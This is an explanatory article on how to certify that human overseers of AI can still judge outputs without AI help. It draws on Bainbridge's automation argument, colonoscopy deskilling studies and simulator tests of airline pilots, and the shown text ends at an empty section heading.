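# Certifying what human overseers can judge without AI help

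## What is an overseer's independent competence?

An overseer is a person assigned to check what an AI system does and step in when something is wrong. Many overseers now use AI tools to do the checking, so it is unclear how good their judgement is without them. Independent (or unaided) competence is how well a person does a specified judging task without AI help. Assisted performance is how well they do the same task with their usual AI tools.

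In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) consider a team that maintains an important software service. Its engineers review every change, but an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking. Reviews go faster, and engineers less often have to diagnose a fault unaided. If the analysis service goes down, or the software changes so much that the service can't reliably check part of it, the team's policy is to have experienced staff review the changes instead. Gan and Gan ask what establishes that those staff can still recognise the errors. Being assigned the role of reviewer doesn't establish this, and neither does a record of good reviews from when the analysis service worked. Everybody notices an outage, but a service that can't reliably check part of the software may keep reporting no errors there, leaving reviewers unaware that they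 have to find the errors themselves.

### Who the overseers are

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that needs explicit assignment and training, so a colleague who happens to notice a bad answer is not an overseer. Reviewers of AI output are the clearest example of overseers. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used an AI assistant, which supplied search results and quotations from websites, to help them judge whether sentences were factually correct. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after a classifier has sorted the queue. Red-teamers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong, and may use other models to write the attacks. Clinicians who work with diagnostic AI both use and oversee it, as when a radiologist overrides a false finding on a scan.

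*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two backgrounds that overseers bring to the role. Domain experts can judge an output because they know the subject, while oversight experts are trained to detect AI failures. In a hospital, the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses is a domain expert, and a clinical safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy may be an oversight expert. The officer might see on a dashboard that the error rate has doubled but be unable to read a scan. A test for the officer should therefore measure whether they can recognise a failing system from its logs and outputs when no automated monitor has flagged a problem, rather than whether they can read scans.

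Competence is also only one of the things an effective overseer needs. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Independent competence falls under knowledge. A skilled reviewer who has no authority to block a release cannot stop it, and even one with that authority can fail for lack of time. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many tried to go through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

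### Person alone, AI alone, and the two together

Accuracy at checking can be measured for the person alone, the AI alone, the person working with the AI, or the person after the AI has gone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimated the first three from the answers of 667 people to a pool of 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right. GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, got 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16.

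Both models are old, and current ones would do far better alone. The more durable finding is that people's ability alone and their ability with AI correlated at only 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, which gives a more precise estimate of solo ability. Even 0.64 is too low for a manager to infer one ability from the other, and a ranking of reviewers by their assisted work would change somewhat if they all worked unaided.

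Part of the reason is that assistance helps most where the AI is already right. On a subset of 122 questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent where the AI had the correct answer. Where the AI was wrong, which is where an overseer is needed, accuracy went from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that whenever examiners have allowed a tool, such as a book or a calculator, the test has measured what a person can do with the tool rather than unaided. AI goes further because it can often complete the whole task, so a candidate who pastes in the question and submits the reply earns a score that measures the AI.

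People may perform differently without AI after they have worked with it. In one observational study of colonoscopy that Gan and Gan cite, the share of AI-free procedures in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI came into routine use. To detect such a change, an organisation needs a score from before it introduced the tool, and many will not have one. They can still measure how well people perform without AI now, which is what a certificate of independent competence covers.

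### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of real errors they detect, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they wrongly flag. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates videos of teaching, gives realistic values for both. The researchers planted known errors among the system's ratings (seeded errors) and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44 per cent of the seeded errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Applied to 100 cases, half of them wrong, these rates give the following results.

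| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 22 (hits) | 28 (misses) | 50 |
| Sound case | 5 (false alarms) | 45 (correct passes) | 50 |

The hit rate is 22 out of 50 and the false-alarm rate is 5 out of 50. Neither rate is very informative without the other. Gan and Gan point out that if a reviewer flagged all 100 cases, a test that counted only misses would record perfect detection.

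The plain percentage of correct decisions is an even worse guide. It is 67 per cent in the table. If only 5 cases in 100 were wrong, which is closer to much ordinary work, someone who passed everything without looking would be right 95 per cent of the time, while reviewers with the same hit and false-alarm rates as these experts would be right about 88 per cent of the time. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which combines the two rates into an index of sensitivity, d′. This index measures how well someone can tell errors from sound cases, separately from how readily they flag things.

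A hit rate also applies only to the kind of error it was measured on. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off. Detecting an error also doesn't guarantee that an overseer will act on it, since the same experts rarely changed their own ratings after spotting a problem.

### Why a bad output gets through

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, is one of several failures that look the same from outside. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may lose their sense of what a draft has left out.

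Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a resident planning treatment for a complex fracture with a system that immediately supplies the classification, the relevant anatomy and a strategy for fixing the bone. The resident may become very good at verifying answers without ever learning to produce them. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, list mis-skilling as a danger alongside deskilling and never-skilling. In mis-skilling, clinicians adopt the AI's errors or biases.

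Automation bias is deference to a machine that leads someone to accept its wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. People whose skills are intact are also prone to it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses the established terms for these errors, commission for the first and omission for the second. A software reviewer who approves a faulty change because the checker raised no warning has made an error of omission.

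An overseer who loses situation awareness still has the skill but has lost track of what the system is currently doing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this.

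A test without AI detects some of these failures better than others. Deskilling appears as a falling score over repeated tests, whereas a reviewer who never acquired the skill scores low from the start and has no earlier level to recover. The test may miss automation bias entirely, because with the AI off there is no advice to defer to. To find it, an organisation has to test people with the AI on, using cases that the AI gets wrong. Training is probably a weak cure for this bias, since Gan and Gan, summarising earlier research, note that it has not prevented the bias even in experts. A refresher course also will not help an operator who needs twenty minutes to catch up with the state of a plant.

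### What a certificate adds to a test

A single test yields a score on some tasks on one day. Peh and colleagues, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, describe four inferences needed to get from a test performance to a decision about a person: from the performance to a score, from the score to other tasks of the same kind, from those tasks to the real job, and from the job to the decision. Each inference needs its own evidence, and whoever issues a certificate vouches for all four.

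The US rules for licensed nuclear reactor operators, as Gan and Gan describe them, illustrate the parts. The task is the operator's functions on shift, and the standard is an operating test that the operator must pass every year. The rules also include a recency requirement, meaning that the holder must have performed the task within a stated recent period. To keep the licence active, the operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision before resuming alone.

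Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could apply these elements to checking AI output by setting a minimum volume of unaided checking, periodically testing reviewers without aid, and supervising the return of those who fall below the minimum. The test would use adjudicated cases, meaning cases whose right answer has been settled independently of the person tested. This is a proposal, not a validated standard. For overseers, the stated task would also have to include an access regime, which specifies the tools a person may use during the test, because being able to review code with a search engine is different from being able to review it without one. The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't specify how to verify their competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable.

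### Bainbridge's argument

An expiry date makes sense only if competence fades. The classic argument that automation makes it fade comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who was writing about process industries and, for some examples, flight decks. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and the duty to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

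Taking over a process requires skill, but operators who only monitor it no longer do the routine work that maintained that skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which demands more skill than usual.

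For people who review text, code or scans, Bainbridge's remarks on knowledge matter more than those on manual control. People retrieve knowledge more efficiently the more often they use it. Working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on whether a decision was right, so people retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge also described never-skilling decades before the term came into use, reporting a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

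Telling overseers to pay attention does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can watch a source for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Even operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge preferred to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot present faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training would have to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the largest investment in training people.

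*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on other researchers' experiments, and it contains no estimate of how fast any skill decays. The argument also depends largely on time pressure. Bainbridge granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not in a hurry, and a reviewer who can delay a software release for a day is in a much better position than an operator with an unstable process. Gan and Gan similarly concede that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay the decision, suspend the service or call on a second independent check. The case for maintaining and testing unaided skill is therefore strongest where the work cannot wait, as when a moderation queue keeps filling while the classifier is down.

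## Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

Bainbridge had no figures for how much skill people lose when a machine does their work. Some now exist for colonoscopy, because hospitals already record what each doctor finds, and doctors in several countries have worked both with and without a detection AI. In the Polish study that Gan and Gan cite, published in 2025, doctors' unaided detection fell after AI arrived. A Norwegian study from June 2026 found no such fall.

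### What the detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and can remove most of them during the procedure. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer afterwards. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the lining.

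The detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma. A hit rate would be the share of existing adenomas that the doctor finds, but it can't be calculated in routine practice because nobody knows how many there were. The detection rate therefore depends on the patients as well as the doctor. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 per cent of younger ones. When a doctor's detection rate falls, the doctor may be missing more adenomas, or the patients may have fewer.

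The AI in these studies analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining, whether or not it is an adenoma). The doctor still steers the camera, decides what each growth is and removes it.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced a detection AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, which allocated procedures by date, with the equipment automatically switching the AI on or off for the day. Doctors therefore performed colonoscopies both with and without AI in the same weeks, and did not choose which patients got the AI.

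The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

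Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for the procedure, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower once the doctors had begun working with AI (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

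### What else could explain the fall

Allocation by date allows a fair comparison between AI days and AI-free days in the same period. But the headline result compares autumn with winter, and allocation by date does not make that comparison fair. Between the two seasons, the patients' median age dropped from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which would raise it. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69, so they do not explain the fall in the detection rate.

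Unmeasured differences between the two groups of patients might explain the apparent loss of skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some such differences are likely, and notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the trial had randomised every patient in the later unaided group. Budzyń and colleagues did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the free capacity for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible source of bias. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also cautioned against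 concluding that AI alone was responsible.

This is harder to resolve because the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the colon lining on the way out. Doctors who hurry find less. The busier lists of early 2022 could have led doctors to hurry, which would have lowered their detection rate without any loss of skill.

On the days when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 patients, no better than they had done without it the previous autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because if using AI had already weakened the doctors in the unaided group, it would appear to add more than it really did. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI before. Another possible explanation for the results is that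 the winter patients had fewer adenomas. The detection rate would then fall on both kinds of day, and AI would raise it by a few points on the days it was used, which matches the figures. The researchers could not separate a loss of skill from a change in patients because they had no group of doctors who worked through the same winter without AI.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) summarise another objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The study's secondary outcomes did not decline significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for one of those outcomes, the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of 20 per cent, while the detection rate dropped by 21 per cent. The number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient, so a fall of the same relative size is harder to distinguish from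 chance.

The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer. The doctors found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, though the interval for the change is wide enough to include a rise or fall of nearly half. They found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique explains that cancers and large polyps are much easier to see than small growths. If the doctors did get worse, it was probably at spotting small adenomas, and it is uncertain how much that harms patients.

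Siddique also concludes that the best performers slipped the most. The evidence is that the two centres with the highest initial rates, 39.7 and 29.4 per cent, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, more than the other two. But a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three regardless. This statistical effect is called regression to the mean, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves offer it as an explanation.

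The fall was uneven among the doctors too. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that chance could explain. The five women performed about a quarter of the unaided colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Their sex may well be incidental, but a result that depends so heavily on five people is a poor guide to how AI will affect other doctors.

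In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be redirecting their attention to other parts of the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question, and that researchers now needed to run trials to determine whether the effect was real. Their reply describes the findings fairly and is considerably more cautious than much of the commentary on the study.

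### Lost skill or less attention?

Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors performed at least 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, so they still got most of their usual practice. The analysis includes about 39 assisted procedures per doctor, which is very little exposure to make someone lose a skill after nearly three decades in the job.

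Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which people who get used to decision support come to rely on it and are then less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide alone. This would be a change in effort or attention rather than deskilling in the strict sense, and it could appear and disappear quickly.

Some evidence on visual search fits this account. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022), which Zhou describes, people watched recordings of colonoscopies with and without a detection AI. Their eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. In another of the December letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov add that viewers with the AI mistook normal lining for polyps more often, and infer that doctors with AI wait for its markings instead of searching systematically. But the experiment found this narrower search while the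 AI was running, and did not show whether it persists once the AI is off, as it would have to for this account to explain the Polish result.

### The Norwegian study

Mori is also an author of the study that found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) and seven were less experienced (100 to 1,000). Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies without AI, then at least 100 with it, then at least 100 after it was removed. The analysis covered 5,013 procedures.

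The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than the adenoma detection rate. The Norwegian quality registry already collects the polyp figure. The doctor judges a polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument, so no laboratory result is needed.

The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. These differences could all be due to chance. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, an adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84), and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues had expected AI to help both groups and the gain to last, but it helped only the less experienced group, and they found no clear sign that the gain lasted.

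The trainees' polyp detection rate was 31.9 per cent in the first phase and 36.3 per cent in the last, but the odds ratio between the two phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which is almost no change. The group's rate rose because the trainees with the lowest original rates did a smaller share of the procedures. Three of the seven trainees performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and these three had had the lowest rates in the first. If every trainee had kept their original rate, the group would have found polyps in about 170 of its 476 final procedures, and the actual number was 173.

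So the reassuring result for trainees comes mostly from four people. The trainees' first-phase and last-phase procedures were also 17 months apart on average, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. The share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found far fewer polyps, also fell from 26 per cent in the trainees' first phase to 15 per cent in the last.

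The fixed order of phases is less of a problem for the experienced doctors, because they had less left to learn and their first and last phases were about ten months apart. It is still a weakness because, as in the Polish study, no comparison group kept working without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have hidden or produced a decline.

### How far the two studies disagree

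The fairest comparison is between the experienced doctors in each study, using odds ratios that neither team adjusted for differences between patients.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counts as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
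| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Rate after AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Timing of the later unaided work | AI-free days, with AI still in use on others | After removal of the AI |

The Norwegian interval excludes 0.70, the best Polish estimate, so a loss that large is unlikely among those six doctors, but a smaller one is still possible. An odds ratio of 0.76, at the bottom of the interval, would reduce a detection rate of 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, a drop large enough to matter to a hospital. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.90. On a rough calculation from the published figures, the estimates from two studies of the same effect would differ by this much about seven or eight times in 100. The Norwegian study therefore found no deskilling, but it did not show that there was none.

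Both intervals probably understate the uncertainty about doctors in general, because individual doctors varied so much. One experienced Norwegian doctor's rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 per cent between the first and last phases. Another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7 per cent, though the final figure is based on only 47 procedures. With six doctors, one or two unusual results can move the average considerably.

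The studies may also have measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which doctors most easily overlook. In Poland, the overall detection rate fell while detection of advanced adenomas held steady. Both results could be right if unaided doctors lose only some of their ability to spot very small growths, because only the Polish measure would show that loss.

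Pedersen and colleagues put more weight on timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A temporary lapse in attention might have passed by the time most of the Norwegian measurements took place. If this is right, the Norwegian finding of no loss applies to overseers whose employer withdrew their AI tool months ago. It offers little reassurance about overseers whose tool has just failed, since their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

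The experienced Norwegians may also have had less reason to depend on AI, since it did not raise their detection rate while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing, and suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it fully.

### A Japanese study with AI in half the rooms

A third study counts against the timing explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors, like the Polish ones, alternated between assisted and unaided work. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. The researchers matched 2,356 assisted procedures with 2,356 unaided ones on similar patients, then tracked detection with a running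 total that rises when doctors do better than a reference rate and falls when they do worse.

The unaided detection rate did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the AI was installed improved in their unaided procedures, and those who started below that rate stayed about the same. However, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The finding also concerns the trend after installation, so it is weaker evidence about a sudden drop in the first few weeks. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

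Henry and East also point out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the unaided group and 16 in the assisted group, although the groups were the same size. They suggest that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small, and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so a doctor would hardly need AI to see them. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching missed.

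That seems the better explanation, but the exchange also exposes a problem with the detection rate, which all of these studies use. The rate became a standard measure because thorough doctors have high rates and their patients get fewer cancers. An AI that points out tiny adenomas can raise the rate without making anyone more thorough, and Henry and East warn that the rate may then stop predicting cancer. This is a reason to test skill by comparing only unaided procedures with each other, as the Polish and Norwegian researchers did.

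### Doctors who trained with AI

The studies of experienced doctors cannot show whether AI prevents people from acquiring a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports on six newly trained doctors at one Polish centre, three of whom had trained with a detection AI and three without. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed independently, all without AI.

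Trainees who had learned with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others, and sessile lesions, which are flat and hard to see, in 12.5 per cent against 7.1 per cent. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the scope, although these times were missing for 38 per cent of procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees had learned to look at everything carefully because of the constant alerts, including the false ones.

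Because the study covered 6,000 procedures, the interval around the difference of about five points in adenoma detection is narrow, from 2.9 to 7.6. But it compared only two groups of three people. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 per cent. With that much natural variation, two groups of three could easily differ by five points. The study was also retrospective, the trainees had various mentors, and nobody knows how well each one detected adenomas during training.

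It does at least show that never-skilling is not inevitable. The type of assistance may matter. A trainee using a detection AI still has to steer the camera, expose the lining and judge every box on the screen, and the AI immediately points out growths they might have overlooked. The orthopaedic resident whose system supplies a finished treatment plan has far less work to learn from.

### Other specialities

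Outside colonoscopy, direct evidence is scarce. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in July and August 2026 and based the review's main findings on nine studies. Only one of them, the Polish study, tested clinicians' unaided performance after a period of working with AI. Sánchez selected studies by judgement and did not aim to be exhaustive, so other such studies may exist. Sánchez treats a finding like this, from a single uncontrolled before-and-after study, as a signal that still needs testing. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers, and bases its concern on studies of other kinds of imaging and on human-factors theory.

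Studies that show radiologists following wrong AI advice cannot fill this gap, because they test people while the AI is on.

### What would settle the question

The medical evidence is strong enough to take the risk of skill loss seriously. Experienced doctors may detect less when they work unaided between periods of working with AI, though there is no good evidence so far that the loss lasts after the AI is removed. The evidence doesn't establish a rate of decay, so it can't be used to decide how often to retest people. It also comes almost entirely from a task in which AI adds a box to the screen and the doctor does the rest. A moderator who sees only the posts that a classifier has flagged gives up much more of the work, and could lose more skill.

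Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works under both conditions in a random order. To answer this question, a trial would have to randomise doctors rather than patients. Half would start using AI straight away, and the other half would work without it for several months before swapping over. Doctors in the AI group would work without it on some randomly chosen days, and the trial would mainly compare their results on those days with the results of doctors who did not yet have AI. Both groups would work through the same months, so a suspended screening programme or a change in the waiting list would affect them equally.

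In a crossover trial, the effects of the first condition usually need to wear off before the second begins. Here researchers also want to measure how those effects wear off, so the first period would provide the cleanest test of whether AI causes a loss of skill. After the swap, repeatedly testing the doctors who had stopped using AI would show whether and how quickly they regained skill.

The trial would need laboratory results for every growth and a withdrawal time for every procedure. Researchers could also show each doctor a fixed set of recordings, with polyps whose positions are already known, at the start and end of each period. This would give a true hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which can't be measured in live patients. The trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, if every procedure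 were independent. Procedures by the same doctor are not independent, so it would need more colonoscopies than that, and many more doctors than the 19 in Poland or the 13 in Norway.

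## What did cockpit automation do to pilots' skills?

Flight simulators let researchers give every pilot the same flight, whereas doctors can't be given the same colonoscopy because patients differ. A simulator reproduces the aircraft, the weather and any fault the experimenters choose, and records how far each pilot strays from the correct path. Several teams have used simulators to test how well airline pilots fly with the automation off. Pilots who had flown little in recent weeks flew less accurately by hand, and in one study pilots navigated and diagnosed faults less well than they handled the controls. None of these studies tested the same pilots before and after they began using automation, so the evidence for a loss of skill is indirect.

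### What the automation took over

Airline pilots once had to read the flight instruments continually, decide how to move the controls and then move them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the systems that now do most of this work. A flight director works out the control movements, and an autopilot and autothrottle carry them out. A flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next. An alerting system monitors the instruments, announces failures and often recommends a remedy.

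Pilots must still be able to do all of this themselves, because any of these systems can fail. They can stay in practice by switching the automation off from time to time, which many airlines allow, and by checking its work during the flight, which airlines expect. For instance, when the computer picks a new point to begin the descent, pilots can make a rough calculation of their own.

### Hand skills and cognitive skills

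Flying by hand requires hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, and cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, tracking the aircraft's position and recognising that something is wrong. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying and tested them four months later. Their hand-eye skills remained good, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same happens to pilots who fly all the time, but with automation.

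The researchers tested 16 volunteer pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged 17,844 flying hours. A co-pilot in the simulator did what the pilots asked but offered no other help. To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route on autopilot, by hand with the flight director's guidance, and by hand without it. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or when the course indicator reached the end of its scale.

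While approaching the airport area, pilots missed 8 per cent of their assigned speeds on autopilot, and 23 and 15 per cent in the two hand-flown conditions. Chance could explain these differences, and the pilots almost never left their course. They had more trouble with the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. During it, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Their hand-eye skills were largely intact, although only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off.

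The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground instead of using the flight management computer. All of them had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. The serious mistakes came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the computer normally keeps track of.

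In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | False airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
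| Strayed from altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many kept following the faulty instrument. At least nine pilots both diagnosed the altimeter fault and strayed from their altitude, so for many of them the diagnosis probably came too late. The false airspeed readings were harder to deal with because no instrument showed the true speed, and half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

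Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers infer that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how closely they follow what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but generally inattentive pilots would also make more errors even if they had lost no skill. With only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

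The comparison between the two kinds of skill is also uneven. Pilots usually fly take-offs and landings by hand, so they get some practice at handling the aircraft, but these pilots got none at navigating by beacon. Their navigation may have been worse because they had practised it less. The 1971 experiment is better evidence that cognitive skills fade faster, since its pilots practised neither for four months.

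### Recent practice and long experience

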